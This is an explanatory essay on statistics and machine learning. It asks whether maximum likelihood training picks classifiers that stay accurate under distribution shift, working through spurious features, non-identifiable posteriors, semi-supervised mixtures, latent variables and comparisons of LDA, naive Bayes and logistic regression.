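# Does maximum likelihood choose classifiers that stay accurate under distribution shift?

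## What does it mean for likelihood to choose a robust boundary?

Maximum likelihood estimation fits a statistical model to data by choosing, from a family of candidates, the model that gives the observed data the highest probability. Ronald Fisher put the method into its modern form between 1912 and 1922. It now underlies the usual way of training classifiers, which assign an input, such as a photograph or a chest X-ray, to one of several classes. Distribution shift occurs when the data a classifier receives in use differ statistically from its training data. A classifier can fit its training data very well and still fail after such a shift, so it matters whether maximum likelihood also tends to choose classifiers that stay accurate.

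### Likelihood and what it minimises

The likelihood of a model is the probability it assigns to the observed data. Suppose a coin lands heads 7 times in 10 tosses, and the model has one parameter θ, the probability of heads. The probability of that exact sequence of tosses is θ⁷(1−θ)³, and it varies with θ as follows.

| θ | Likelihood | Average log-likelihood per toss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00098 | −0.693 |
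| 0.7 | 0.00222 | −0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.00048 | −0.765 |

Statisticians usually maximize the logarithm of the likelihood, because it turns a product into a sum and has its maximum at the same θ. Here its derivative is 7/θ − 3/(1−θ), which equals zero at θ = 0.7, so the maximum likelihood estimate is the observed frequency of heads.

With unlimited data the method has a second description. Let p be the true distribution of an observation z, and q a model of it. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from p to q is

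KL(p||q) = Σ p(z) log [p(z)/q(z)],

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous data. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q and p are the same distribution. Splitting the logarithm gives Σ p(z) log p(z) minus Σ p(z) log q(z). The first sum does not depend on the model. The second is the average log-likelihood that q would reach on an endless supply of data from p. Raising the average log-likelihood therefore lowers the divergence by exactly the same amount, and the maximum likelihood model is the member of the family with the smallest KL(p||q). If the coin's true θ is 0.7, the fair-coin model lies 0.693 − 0.611 = 0.082 nats away from the truth, a nat being the unit that comes with natural logarithms.

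A model family is well-specified if it contains the true distribution, and misspecified if it does not. In a well-specified family, the smallest possible divergence is zero, and under mild conditions maximum likelihood converges to the true distribution as the data accumulate. In a misspecified family, it converges to the member with the smallest divergence instead. The formula weights each outcome by its probability under the training distribution p and does not involve the test distribution. Common outcomes under p therefore count heavily, rare ones count very little, and outcomes with zero probability contribute nothing.

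### From likelihood to a decision boundary

For a classifier each observation is a pair: an input x and its label y. The joint probability of the pair factorises, and its logarithm splits into two parts:

log p(x,y) = log p(x) + log p(y|x).

The joint likelihood, on the left, is the probability of the inputs together with the labels. The two terms on the right are the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the inputs alone, and the conditional likelihood, which is the probability of the labels given the inputs. An invented set of 100 dog photographs, in which the only input is the background, illustrates the arithmetic.

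| Background | Huskies | Other dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 40 | 10 |
| Grass | 0 | 50 |

Half the photographs have snow, so p(snow) = 0.5, and 80% of those show huskies, so p(husky|snow) = 0.8. The joint probability of snow and husky is the product, 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Its natural logarithm is the sum of the other two, ln 0.5 + ln 0.8 = −0.693 − 0.223 = −0.916.

The class posterior, p(y|x), is the probability that an input x belongs to class y. When all mistakes are equally bad, the best answer is the class with the highest posterior. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where that answer changes, which with two classes is where the posterior equals one half. In the table, the boundary falls between snow and grass. For real photographs, which have thousands of pixel values, it is a surface in a space with very many dimensions. The boundary depends only on p(y|x), so log p(x) doesn't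 affect it, even though log p(x) contributes to the joint likelihood.

A classifier can reach the posterior by two routes. A discriminative classifier models p(y|x) directly, as logistic regression does and as most neural networks for classification do. A generative classifier models p(x|y), the distribution of inputs within each class, along with the class frequencies p(y), and then applies Bayes' rule:

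p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / Σ p(x|y′) p(y′),

where the sum runs over all classes y′. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trace the generative approach back at least to Fisher's discriminant analysis of 1936. For the dogs, the generative route starts from p(snow|husky) = 1 and p(husky) = 0.4, together with p(snow|other) = 1/6 and p(other) = 0.6. Bayes' rule then gives 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, the same figure as the direct count. The agreement is no surprise, since the table leaves every combination of background and breed free to take its own probability.

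### Robust to what?

A classifier is robust if it stays accurate when the data change, but no classifier stays accurate under every possible change. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives an extreme example in which the photographs of cats and dogs stay the same but every label flips. We can't tell from the unlabelled photographs whether the labels have flipped, and a classifier that was right before the flip is wrong after it. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) likewise calls it impossible to correct a classifier from unlabelled test data without assumptions about how the distribution changes. We therefore have to specify a shift before we can answer whether likelihood chooses the robust model.

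Covariate shift is a change in p(x) while p(y|x) stays the same. The textbook's example is a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then used on cartoons. The inputs look quite different, but the rule that connects a picture to its label is the same. Assuming that this rule stays the same is most natural when the input causes the label.

Label shift is the reverse case, in which p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same. It suits problems where the label causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms. Lipton and his co-authors imagine a pneumonia classifier trained on X-rays of patients of whom 0.1% have the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia presumably looks the same on an X-ray as it did in the training data, but more patients have it, and a classifier that assumes the old base rate will underestimate its probability in doubtful cases. By Bayes'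 rule, a change in base rate multiplies the posterior odds for every X-ray by the same factor. If the true rate had risen from 0.1% to 5%, that factor would be about 53, and an X-ray that used to indicate a 5% probability of pneumonia would now indicate about 73%. The change in base rate moves the correct decision boundary, even though each class looks the same as before.

In the remaining kind of change, a correlation that held in training later breaks. Suppose every husky in the training photographs stands on snow, and at test time some stand on grass. A classifier that relies on the shape of a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog and one that detects white pixels in the lower half of the picture may both label the training huskies correctly, but only the first recognises a husky on grass. The animal's appearance is a core feature, which means that its relation to the label persists under the shift.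 Snow is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in training, but that relation changes under the shift. Which features count as spurious again depends on the shift, and a snow detector would do no harm if huskies also appeared only on snow at test time.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), a paper on explaining classifiers' predictions, reports an experiment designed to produce this failure, with the animals swapped. The researchers chose 20 training photographs in which all the wolves had snow behind them and none of the huskies did. On 60 other photographs, the resulting classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

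That training set was rigged, but the same paper includes an example in which the data was not. A classifier trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism was 94.0% accurate on held-out posts but only 57.3% accurate on web pages about the same subjects, not much better than chance. The posts contained clues, such as author names and header information, that did not carry over to web pages. After the researchers removed many of these features by hand, accuracy fell to 88.6% on the held-out posts and rose to 69.0% on the web pages. Choosing between the two classifiers by their accuracy on held-out posts would therefore have selected the one that did worse on web pages. These scores are accuracies, not likelihoods, so they don't settle anything about maximum likelihood itself, but they show that a classifier can fit the original source better and still perform worse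 on a new one.

These kinds of shift overlap. If x is the whole photograph, a husky on grass is still a husky, so p(y|x) has not changed and the move from snow to grass is a covariate shift. If x is only the background, as in the table above, p(husky|grass) has risen from zero to a positive value, so the move is not a covariate shift. Dive into Deep Learning has a real example with the same ambiguity. A startup wanted a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. It had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it used university students as the healthy group. Telling the two groups apart would have been easy, since they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and much else unrelated to the disease. The textbook classifies this as extreme covariate shift, but one could equally well say that age was a spurious feature created by the recruitment.

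### Measuring robustness and fit

Average accuracy can hide a dependence on spurious features, because the examples that would expose it are rare. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) divides the data into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature, and measures worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy over these groups. Its Waterbirds dataset pastes photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land, mostly matching the bird to its habitat. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images (1.2%) show a waterbird on land, so in data with those proportions a classifier could get every such bird wrong and lose just over one percentage point of average accuracy. With standard training, a neural network scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. Worst-group accuracy is the natural measure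 when the shift only changes how often each group occurs, because no mixture of the groups can bring overall accuracy below it.

A different measure, the log loss, captures how well a classifier fits the labels. It is the average of −log p(y|x) over the examples, where y is the true label, so a lower loss means a higher conditional likelihood. An example's loss is 0.223 nats if the classifier gives the true label a probability of 0.8, 0.693 nats at 0.5, and 4.6 nats at 0.01. The loss is infinite if the true label gets a probability of zero, as happens for a husky on grass in the dog table.

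Log loss depends on the probability a classifier gives each true label, whereas accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary each input falls. The two measures can therefore rank classifiers differently, even without distribution shift. For example, two classifiers might label the same 100 photographs, each from one of two classes. The first gives the true label a probability of 0.51 every time, so it makes no mistakes and has a log loss of 0.673. The second gives the true label 0.99 on 95 photographs and 0.40 on the other five, so it makes five mistakes but has a log loss of 0.055. The second classifier has a much higher likelihood despite being less accurate. Maximum likelihood thus chooses a boundary only indirectly, by choosing the probabilities that determine it.

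### Three possible answers

Once we specify the shift, we can ask whether a model that stays accurate under it has a higher likelihood on the training data than one that doesn't. In the husky example, suppose one classifier uses only the dog and the other uses only the background. Each relies on a single clue that matches the label in its own fixed share of the training photographs, whichever label the clue indicates. Each classifier then maximizes its likelihood by assigning that share as the probability of the label its clue indicates.

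If the dog's appearance gives the right label 95% of the time and the background does so 90% of the time, the log losses are 0.199 and 0.325 nats per photograph. Likelihood then favours the robust model, which uses appearance, and over a thousand photographs the difference adds up to an overwhelming 127 nats or so. But dogs turn away from the camera and pictures blur, so appearance might be right only 90% of the time while the background is right 95% of the time. Likelihood then favours the background model by the same margin, and collecting more photographs of the same kind widens the gap. If both clues match the label equally often, including when both match it in every training photograph, the two classifiers have the same likelihood, and something other than likelihood determines which boundary the learner chooses.

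## Can two models fit the same inputs equally well and classify them differently?

Two models can fit the same inputs equally well and classify them differently, because the same distribution of inputs is compatible with every possible decision boundary. The husky classifiers were compared by their likelihood on labelled photographs. Unlabelled photographs are much cheaper, but a model can fit them accurately without learning where one class ends and the next begins.

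### One distribution of inputs, any posterior

Take two classes, 0 and 1, any distribution of inputs p(x), and any function h(x) whose values lie between 0 and 1. Define the joint probabilities as

p(x, y=1) = p(x) h(x)

p(x, y=0) = p(x) [1 − h(x)].

Both expressions are nonnegative. At each x they sum to p(x), which sums to 1 over all inputs, so they form a valid joint distribution whose marginal over inputs is the original p(x). Dividing the top expression by p(x) gives the class posterior, p(y=1|x) = h(x), wherever p(x) > 0.

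The likelihood of N unlabelled inputs under this model is the product p(x₁)p(x₂)…p(x_N). Since h doesn't appear in it, every choice of h gives the same likelihood, however many inputs there are. Replacing h with 1 − h reverses every prediction, which turns a classifier with 95% accuracy into one with 5%, but leaves the likelihood unchanged. The posterior is therefore not identifiable from p(x), meaning that the distribution of the observed data doesn't determine it.

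The tutorial slides *Inductive Semi-supervised Learning* make the same point with two sets of parameters, one for p(x) and one for p(y|x). Unlabelled inputs provide information about the parameters of p(x). They can provide information about the parameters of p(y|x) only if the learner has already linked the two sets, through the choice of model family or a prior over hypotheses.

### Four clusters and two labellings

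Suppose the inputs are points in a plane. They come from four equally common clusters, centred at (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), each with variance 1 in every direction. Ann assigns a point to class 1 if its cluster is on the right, and Ben does so if its cluster is in the upper half. They label the same points, so p(x) is the same for both, but they disagree about the lower-right and upper-left clusters, which hold half the inputs.

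By Bayes' rule, a point with horizontal coordinate x₁ and vertical coordinate x₂ has posterior probability 1/(1 + e^(−6x₁)) of belonging on the right and 1/(1 + e^(−2x₂)) of belonging to the upper half. Ann's decision boundary is therefore the vertical axis and Ben's is the horizontal axis. The best possible classifier gets Ann's label right about 99.9% of the time, but Ben's only 84% of the time, because the upper and lower clusters overlap.

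If x₁ measured the brightness of the background and x₂ the shape of the dog, Ann would classify photographs by their scenery and Ben by the animal in them. A learner could not tell from unlabelled photographs whether to imitate Ann or Ben.

A restricted model family can break the tie. Suppose the learner must describe each class with a single Gaussian, the familiar bell-shaped distribution. Each class contains two clusters, so its Gaussian has to stretch over both. Ann's classes need to stretch only vertically, where the centres lie 1 above and 1 below the middle, and this raises the vertical variance from 1 to 1 + 1² = 2. Ben's classes have to stretch horizontally, and their variance rises from 1 to 1 + 3² = 10. The average log-density of a two-dimensional Gaussian fitted to its own class is

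−log(2πe) − ½ log(v₁v₂),

where v₁ and v₂ are the variances along the two axes. The product v₁v₂ is 2 for Ann's classes and 10 for Ben's, so Ann's labelling scores higher by ½ log(10/2) = ½ log 5, or about 0.80 nats per labelled example. The joint log-likelihood splits into its usual two parts as follows.

| Average log-likelihood, in nats | Ann (left/right) | Ben (upper/lower) |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs with labels, log p(x,y) | −3.878 | −4.682 |
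| Inputs alone, log p(x) | −3.874 | −4.326 |
| Labels given inputs, log p(y\|x) | −0.004 | −0.356 |

Ann's advantage does not depend on which label the user meant. About 0.45 nats of it come from the inputs alone and are due entirely to the model family. If each class could be a mixture of two Gaussians, both labellings would reproduce the true p(x) exactly, and this part of the gap would disappear. The other 0.35 nats arise because Ben's clusters overlap, which makes his labels harder to predict.

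A mixture of two Gaussians fitted without labels would still separate the inputs into the left and right groups. With one Gaussian on each side, the model's log-likelihood is only 0.010 nats per input below the true distribution's −3.864. The model would therefore describe the photographs very well but classify them by background, even if the user wanted the dogs sorted by shape.

### When unlabelled inputs help

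Semi-supervised learning, which trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, works often enough in practice that some assumption must connect the distribution of the inputs to their labels. Sinha and Belkin, in *The Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Examples when the Model is Imperfect*, describe the simplest and best understood case, in which the inputs follow an identifiable mixture and each class is exactly one of its components.

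Mixtures of Gaussians are identifiable up to renaming. If two such mixtures, each written with distinct components and positive weights, have the same p(x), then they have the same components with the same weights, possibly in a different order. With enough unlabelled data, a learner can therefore recover the shape of every class. It still needs a few labels to learn which component is "husky" and which is "other".

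Castelli and Cover (1995), in *On the exponential value of labeled samples*, worked out how few labelled examples are needed. They assumed that the learner knows both components completely but not which name belongs to which, and showed that its error then falls exponentially fast towards the lowest possible error as labelled examples arrive. Ben's problem illustrates this if we keep only the vertical coordinate, which leaves two clusters of variance 1 centred at 1 and −1. Each labelled example is evidence about which cluster is called "upper". After n of them, the probability that the learner has swapped the names is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −√n.

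| Labelled examples | Chance of swapped names | Error on a new input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 26.7% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 17.4% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 16.0% |

The lowest possible error here is 15.9%, so using more than nine labels would barely reduce the error. A learner without unlabelled data would also have to estimate the clusters' positions from those nine points.

The same reasoning applies to the four clusters if the learner fits four Gaussians. The learner can then locate all four from unlabelled inputs, and Ann's and Ben's labellings are two ways of grouping them. Labels from the lower-right cluster distinguish the two schemes, because Ann calls those points class 1 and Ben calls them class 0. No number of labels from the upper-right cluster would do so, because Ann and Ben agree there. Training photographs in which every husky stands on snow have the same weakness.

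### When unlabelled inputs do harm

All this assumed that the mixture model was correct. Cozman, Cohen and Cirelo (2003), in *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models*, showed that unlabelled data can increase a classifier's error even when more labelled data would reduce it. They attribute the increase to bias, the part of the error that doesn't average out with more data.

The reason lies in what the learner maximizes. If a fraction λ of the examples carry labels, the average log-likelihood per example is

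λ E[log p(x,y)] + (1 − λ) E[log p(x)] = E[log p(x)] + λ E[log p(y|x)],

where E is the average over the true distribution. In a well-specified family, the true distribution maximizes both terms, so it doesn't matter how the data divide into labelled and unlabelled. In a misspecified family, the model that best describes the inputs and the model that best predicts the labels can be different members. Adding unlabelled examples lowers λ and moves the solution towards the model that describes the inputs.

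The four clusters give an extreme case. Suppose the user wants Ben's labels and the learner again has one Gaussian per class. This family is misspecified because each of Ben's classes consists of two clusters, but it contains a model with exactly the right boundary. A learner with plenty of labels finds that model and reaches 84% accuracy. A second model puts one Gaussian on the left and one on the right. Its loss is about 9 nats per label, because it always gives one label nearly all the probability and that label is wrong half the time. But it fits the inputs better than the first model by 0.45 nats each, whether or not they are labelled. The two models have equal likelihood at λ = 0.052, so the second has the higher likelihood when fewer than about 5% of the examples are labelled.

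With only 100 labelled examples, the learner would place its boundary near the horizontal axis. If it then received 10,000 unlabelled inputs, λ would drop to about 1%. The left/right model, which separates upper from lower only at chance accuracy, would then have a total log-likelihood about 3,700 nats higher than the upper/lower model's.

Real mixture models fall somewhere between this and the ideal case. Sinha and Belkin analysed how the value of labelled and unlabelled examples depends on the size of the imperfection when an identifiable mixture can model the data closely but not perfectly. In practice, the fit to the inputs is a poor guide to whether the imperfection matters. In the four-cluster example, a model whose fit fell short by only 0.010 nats per input had a useless boundary.

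### Latent variables and their names

The class of an unlabelled input is a latent variable, meaning a quantity that appears in the model but not in the data. Scientists often fit models with latent variables because they care more about those variables than about the predictions. These models have the same ambiguity, because two of them can fit the data equally well and give different values for the latent variables.

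In factor analysis, which psychologists use to explain test scores by a few hidden abilities, two models with different factors can fit the scores equally well. Suppose one model uses two independent, normally distributed factors, verbal ability v and mathematical ability m, both with variance 1. Another model could instead use (v + m)/√2 and (v − m)/√2, which we might call "general ability" and "preference for words over numbers". These are also independent and normal with variance 1. If we adjust the weights that connect them to the tests, the new model gives every set of scores exactly the same probability as the old one, so we couldn't determine which pair is real from any number of test scores.

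In 1984 the statistician Brian Everitt criticised researchers for naming factors and then treating them as things that exist apart from the measurements. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes the passage at length. In his view, a latent variable is nothing more than what the observed variables and the model's specification contain. He still thought latent variables were useful to a scientist who starts with a theory and is willing to assume that they represent its constructs.

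Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* makes a related argument about models that leave something out. In his example, x is information about a consumer, y is the drink the consumer buys, and the latent variable z is the consumer's utility, a number for how much they value each drink. An economist fits the model to predict purchases, then reads off the utilities. Steinhardt says this gives the correct distribution over z if the model is well-specified and there is enough data. But suppose people prefer cold drinks on warm days and the data don't include the temperature. The model may then attribute the preference to another variable that varied with temperature. It may also assign more uncertainty to everyone's utility, or move the utilities of different drinks closer together so that random choice explains more of the variation. Any of these can improve the predictions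 while distorting z, so that it no longer matches the consumer's actual utility.

Despite the distortion, predictions may stay accurate for shoppers like those in the data, but there is no reason to expect them to be accurate under a new pricing scheme. Steinhardt gives a more consequential example, timber auctions, where a designer has to know what bidders really value to predict how they would behave under different rules.

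In a comment on the post, Narang replied that misspecification isn't needed for this, because a well-specified model with too little data can go wrong too. In his toy example, a very flexible classifier fits its training data exactly and does well on ordinary inputs but badly when an adversary perturbs them slightly. He attributed the problem to data that are either too scarce or, if plentiful, not rich enough to identify the latent variable. Scarcity is a fair addition to Steinhardt's account. But factor analysis is a counterexample to Narang's further claim that plentiful data can fail in this way only under a misspecified model, since both pairs of factors belong to well-specified models and fit equally well even with unlimited data. Steinhardt's claim about well-specified models needs the same correction, because it holds only if the latent variable is identifiable.

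Another commenter objected that a sufficiently capable learner would not stay with a bad model. If it fit a straight line to curved data, it would notice the poor fit and try a quadratic. This would help with the missing temperature if the poor fit were detectable from the purchase data. It wouldn't help the learner choose between two models that already predict the observations equally well, because neither fits poorly.

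Statisticians have not settled what the parameters of a misspecified model mean. The notebook page *Misspecification in Statistical Models* (2026) lists their interpretation as something its author wants to understand better. Steinhardt suggests judging an inferred value by whether it supports good predictions in many different situations, including some that never occurred. He acknowledges that it is less clear how to train a model to meet this standard, since the learner usually has no data from those situations.

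### When two models must share a latent variable

Despite this freedom, people seem to end up with many of the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, asked what would guarantee this. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models make identical predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may use different latent variables. Each agent's latent must satisfy mediation, meaning that X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent, so the latent accounts for everything they have in common. Alice wants to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever one he has chosen.

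She can be sure if and only if her latent also satisfies redundancy, meaning that X₁ and X₂ each determine it on their own. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent with both properties a natural latent. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can determine the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once we know it, the detailed states of two distant chunks are independent.

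The exact version has a short proof. If Alice's latent is redundant, it equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Given Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so Alice's latent has a single possible value once we know Bob's, which makes it a function of his. Conversely, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each accounts for whatever the two share. If Alice's latent is a function of each of these choices, it is redundant.

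The result still holds approximately when its conditions are only nearly met. Wentworth and Lorell take a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and flip it in two batches of 1,000. The majority outcome is nearly always the same in both batches, so the first batch's majority is nearly redundant. The first batch's flips determine it exactly, and the second batch's flips leave an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Since the flips are independent given the bias, the theorem implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

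Redundancy requires each part to determine the latent almost completely. A weaker, stochastic version requires only that each part alone be as informative about the latent as both together. In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that whenever an approximate latent of the weaker kind exists, one of the stricter kind does too, but their proof had a fatal flaw. David Lorell announced a computer-checked proof in August 2026, in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*. It shows that the total error of the stricter latent is at most 1,771 times that of the weaker one, and contributors to the discussion have since reported a factor of 96. Even with a factor of 96, the bound allows a total error of 0.01 bits to grow to 0.96 bits, almost as much information as a two-way class label can contain.

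The four clusters have no natural latent across their two coordinates except a constant one. The coordinates are independent, so a constant latent satisfies mediation, and by the theorem any redundant latent must be constant too. Ann's label depends only on x₁ and Ben's only on x₂, so neither is redundant. This fits the likelihood result that a model can predict the inputs perfectly without using either label.

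Photographs are more promising, since many parts of a picture carry information about the same animal. But Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂, and the result depends heavily on that division. If X₁ and X₂ are two photographs of one dog in different places, they have mostly the dog in common. If they are the upper and lower halves of one photograph, or two photographs from the same snowy field, they also share the snow, and a latent variable that mediates between them has to include it. Two models could then agree completely about a latent that combines a core feature with a spurious one.

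## Why do joint and conditional likelihood draw different boundaries?

In the four-cluster example, a large number of unlabelled inputs moved the boundary away from the user's labels. Labelling every example doesn't remove this effect, because the joint likelihood still includes log p(x), the part that describes the inputs, whereas the conditional likelihood includes only log p(y|x). The difference is easiest to see by comparing two old methods that draw the same kind of boundary and differ only in what they maximize.

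### Two ways to fit a straight boundary

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) is a generative classifier. It assumes that the inputs in each class follow a Gaussian distribution, and that the classes have different means but the same variances and correlations. With a single input x, class means μ₀ and μ₁, a shared variance σ² and class frequencies π₀ and π₁, Bayes' rule gives

log [p(y=1|x) / p(y=0|x)] = log(π₁/π₀) + [(x − μ₀)² − (x − μ₁)²] / 2σ².

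The left side is called the log-odds. It is positive when class 1 is more probable and zero on the decision boundary. When we expand the two squares, the x² terms cancel because the variances are equal, which leaves

log-odds = log(π₁/π₀) + [(μ₁ − μ₀)/σ²] × [x − (μ₀ + μ₁)/2].

This is a straight line in x. If the classes are equally common, it crosses zero halfway between the two means. With many inputs, the same cancellation makes the boundary a flat surface.

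Logistic regression, a discriminative classifier, assumes that the log-odds equal a + bx, or equivalently p(y=1|x) = 1/(1 + e^(−(a+bx))), and makes no assumption about how the inputs are distributed. It uses the a and b that maximize the conditional likelihood. LDA instead maximizes the joint likelihood by setting each class's mean to the average of its inputs and σ² to the inputs' average squared distance from their class means. It then calculates a and b from these estimates.

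Both methods can therefore represent the same boundaries and posteriors. If the LDA assumptions are true, they also converge to the same answer with more data, because the true distribution then maximizes both likelihoods.

But logistic regression can be well-specified when LDA isn't, because many joint distributions have the same log-odds. *Markov Property in Generative Classifiers* (Varando, Bielza and colleagues, 2018) describes all the joint distributions that share a given log-odds function when the inputs are categories. For a continuous example, suppose a waiting time x follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 in one class and mean 5 in the other, and the classes are equally common. The log-odds are then 0.8x − log 5, which is a straight line, so logistic regression finds the right boundary, at 2.01, and has an error of 23%. LDA puts its boundary at 3, halfway between the means,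 and has an error of 25%. More data would not help LDA, because its estimates of the means are already correct and only the Gaussian shape is wrong.

### How much the inputs help

If the Gaussian assumptions do hold, modeling the distribution of the inputs reduces the number of examples needed. Efron (1975) compared how quickly LDA and logistic regression approach the lowest possible error. Each method's excess error, the amount above that minimum, shrinks in proportion to one over the number of examples. Efron found that the relative efficiency of logistic regression, defined as LDA's excess error divided by logistic regression's in the limit of many examples, is typically between one half and two thirds. At one half, logistic regression needs twice as many examples to do as well as LDA.

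The figure depends on how far apart the classes are. Lee and Wang, in *Does Modeling Lead to More Accurate Classification?*, reproduce his values for two equally common classes.

| Distance between class means, in standard deviations | Lowest possible error | Relative efficiency of logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 0.995 |
| 2 | 15.9% | 0.899 |
| 3 | 6.7% | 0.641 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.343 |

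When the classes lie far apart, almost every label is easy to predict. An easily predicted example has very little effect on logistic regression, because its conditional likelihood hardly changes when the boundary moves a little. LDA still uses the example to estimate the mean of its class. Lee and Wang found that LDA's excess error also shrank faster than logistic regression's at ordinary sample sizes, in simulations with five inputs and 50 to 1,000 examples.

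They also broke the LDA assumptions by making the variance of one class up to four times that of the other. The ideal boundary is then curved, so no straight one can match it. With unlimited data, LDA still came closer to the best straight boundary than logistic regression did. Logistic regression finds the straight boundary with the lowest log loss, which need not be the one with the fewest errors, so a misspecified joint model doesn't always give the worse boundary.

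### Few examples and many inputs

The number of inputs matters as well as the number of examples. *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) compares logistic regression with naive Bayes, a generative classifier that assumes the inputs are independent within each class. Under this assumption, the log-odds are a sum with one term for each input. If every input is 0 or 1, that sum is linear, so naive Bayes draws a linear boundary, as logistic regression does.

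They concluded that the discriminative method has lower error once data are plentiful, but that the generative one may approach its own, higher error limit much sooner. With n input features, naive Bayes may need only on the order of log n examples, whereas logistic regression needs on the order of n.

The logarithm appears because naive Bayes estimates each of its probabilities separately, by counting. Suppose there are m examples in each class. The chance that any one estimate is off by more than 0.1 is at most 2e^(−0.02m), and there are 2n such estimates, one for each input in each class. To be 95% sure that all of them are within 0.1, 450 examples per class are enough for 100 inputs and 680 are enough for 10,000, so multiplying the number of inputs by 100 requires only about 50% more examples.

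Small errors in n estimates could still add up to a large error in the log-odds. Ng and Jordan therefore also require that the log-odds are rarely close to zero. This tends to hold if a fixed share of the inputs carry information about the label, because the log-odds then grow with the number of inputs, and a small error in each term seldom changes the sign of the log-odds.

They tested the prediction on 15 datasets from a public repository, averaging results over 1,000 random train-test splits. Naive Bayes usually did better with few training examples, and logistic regression usually caught up or overtook it as the number of examples grew. In a few cases logistic regression never caught up, mostly on datasets too small to show what would happen with more examples.

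Ng and Jordan's proof for plentiful data applies to a version of logistic regression that directly minimizes the number of training errors. This version can't end up with more errors than naive Bayes, because it can draw every boundary that naive Bayes can. Ordinary logistic regression maximizes the conditional likelihood, so the same argument guarantees only that its log loss will be no higher than naive Bayes's.

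Ng and Jordan give two reasons why their gap is much larger than Efron's. First, Efron's version of LDA estimates the correlations between all pairs of inputs, which takes a number of examples at least proportional to n. Second, he assumed that the Gaussian model was correct, so both methods had the same limiting error, and the generative method did not have a higher one that it could reach with fewer examples.

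Even with unlimited data, naive Bayes has a higher error than logistic regression when its inputs repeat one another. Suppose clue A matches the label 80% of the time, clue B matches it 90% of the time, and the two are independent within each class. When they disagree, the best choice is to follow B, because it provides log 9 = 2.20 nats of evidence and A provides log 4 = 1.39. Now suppose the data contain A twice. Naive Bayes treats the copies as independent and counts 2.77 nats for A, so it follows A and its accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. Logistic regression can divide A's weight between the two copies and keep the accuracy at 90%. In a photograph of a dog, A could be snow and B the dog's shape, and the copies of A would be the many patches that show snow.

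Lee and Wang measured how much this assumption increases error in simulations with 100 inputs and 100 examples. Only one input had a different mean in the two classes, and every pair of inputs had the same correlation. They compared LDA that ignores correlations (a form of naive Bayes) with logistic regression that penalizes large weights. The lowest possible error was 15.9%, and the table shows how far each method's error exceeded it, in percentage points.

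| Correlation between inputs | LDA ignoring correlations | Penalized logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.5 | 15.7 |
| 0.1 | 12.1 | 15.5 |
| 0.3 | 19.8 | 14.5 |
| 0.5 | 24.5 | 13.4 |

When the inputs are uncorrelated, the independence assumption is true and cuts the excess error almost in half, but at a correlation of 0.3 the assumption already increases it.

### One class with a distant cluster

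A misspecified joint model can also go wrong because of examples that are very easy to classify. Suppose a blood test measures one substance, and half the people tested are ill. Readings have mean 0 in healthy people (class 0) and mean 2 in 90% of ill people (class 1). The other 10% of ill people are extreme cases, whose readings have mean 20. The variance is 1 within each of these three groups.

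The mean of class 1 is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8. LDA places the boundary halfway between 0 and 3.8, at 1.9, so it misses nearly half of the ordinary ill people. The extreme cases barely affect logistic regression. Among ordinary readings, the true log-odds are 2x − 2 + log 0.9, a straight line that crosses zero at 1.05. At a reading of 20, this line gives log-odds of about 38, which correctly makes illness practically certain. A straight line therefore describes the posterior almost perfectly, even though two Gaussians with equal variance describe the readings badly.

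| With unlimited data | Boundary | Error | Log loss, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | 1.90 | 22.1% | 0.56 |
| Logistic regression | 1.05 | 15.0% | 0.34 |

If the extreme readings were around 40 instead of 20, they would be even easier to classify, but LDA's boundary would move to 2.9 and its error would rise to 37%. Logistic regression's boundary would stay where it was.

The LDA family contains models with the better boundary. Lowering both means by 0.85 and refitting the variance puts the boundary at 1.05. This reduces the average joint log-likelihood by only 0.02 nats, because the shared variance is already 15.6 to cover the extreme cases, and shifting the means by less than one unit changes such a wide distribution very little. But the loss adds up to more than 22 nats over a thousand examples, so the joint likelihood is still clearly higher for the boundary with more errors.

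The difference persists under a shift. If the test moves to a clinic that sees no extreme cases, LDA's error rises to 24.4%, while logistic regression's is 15.9%, almost exactly the lowest possible there.

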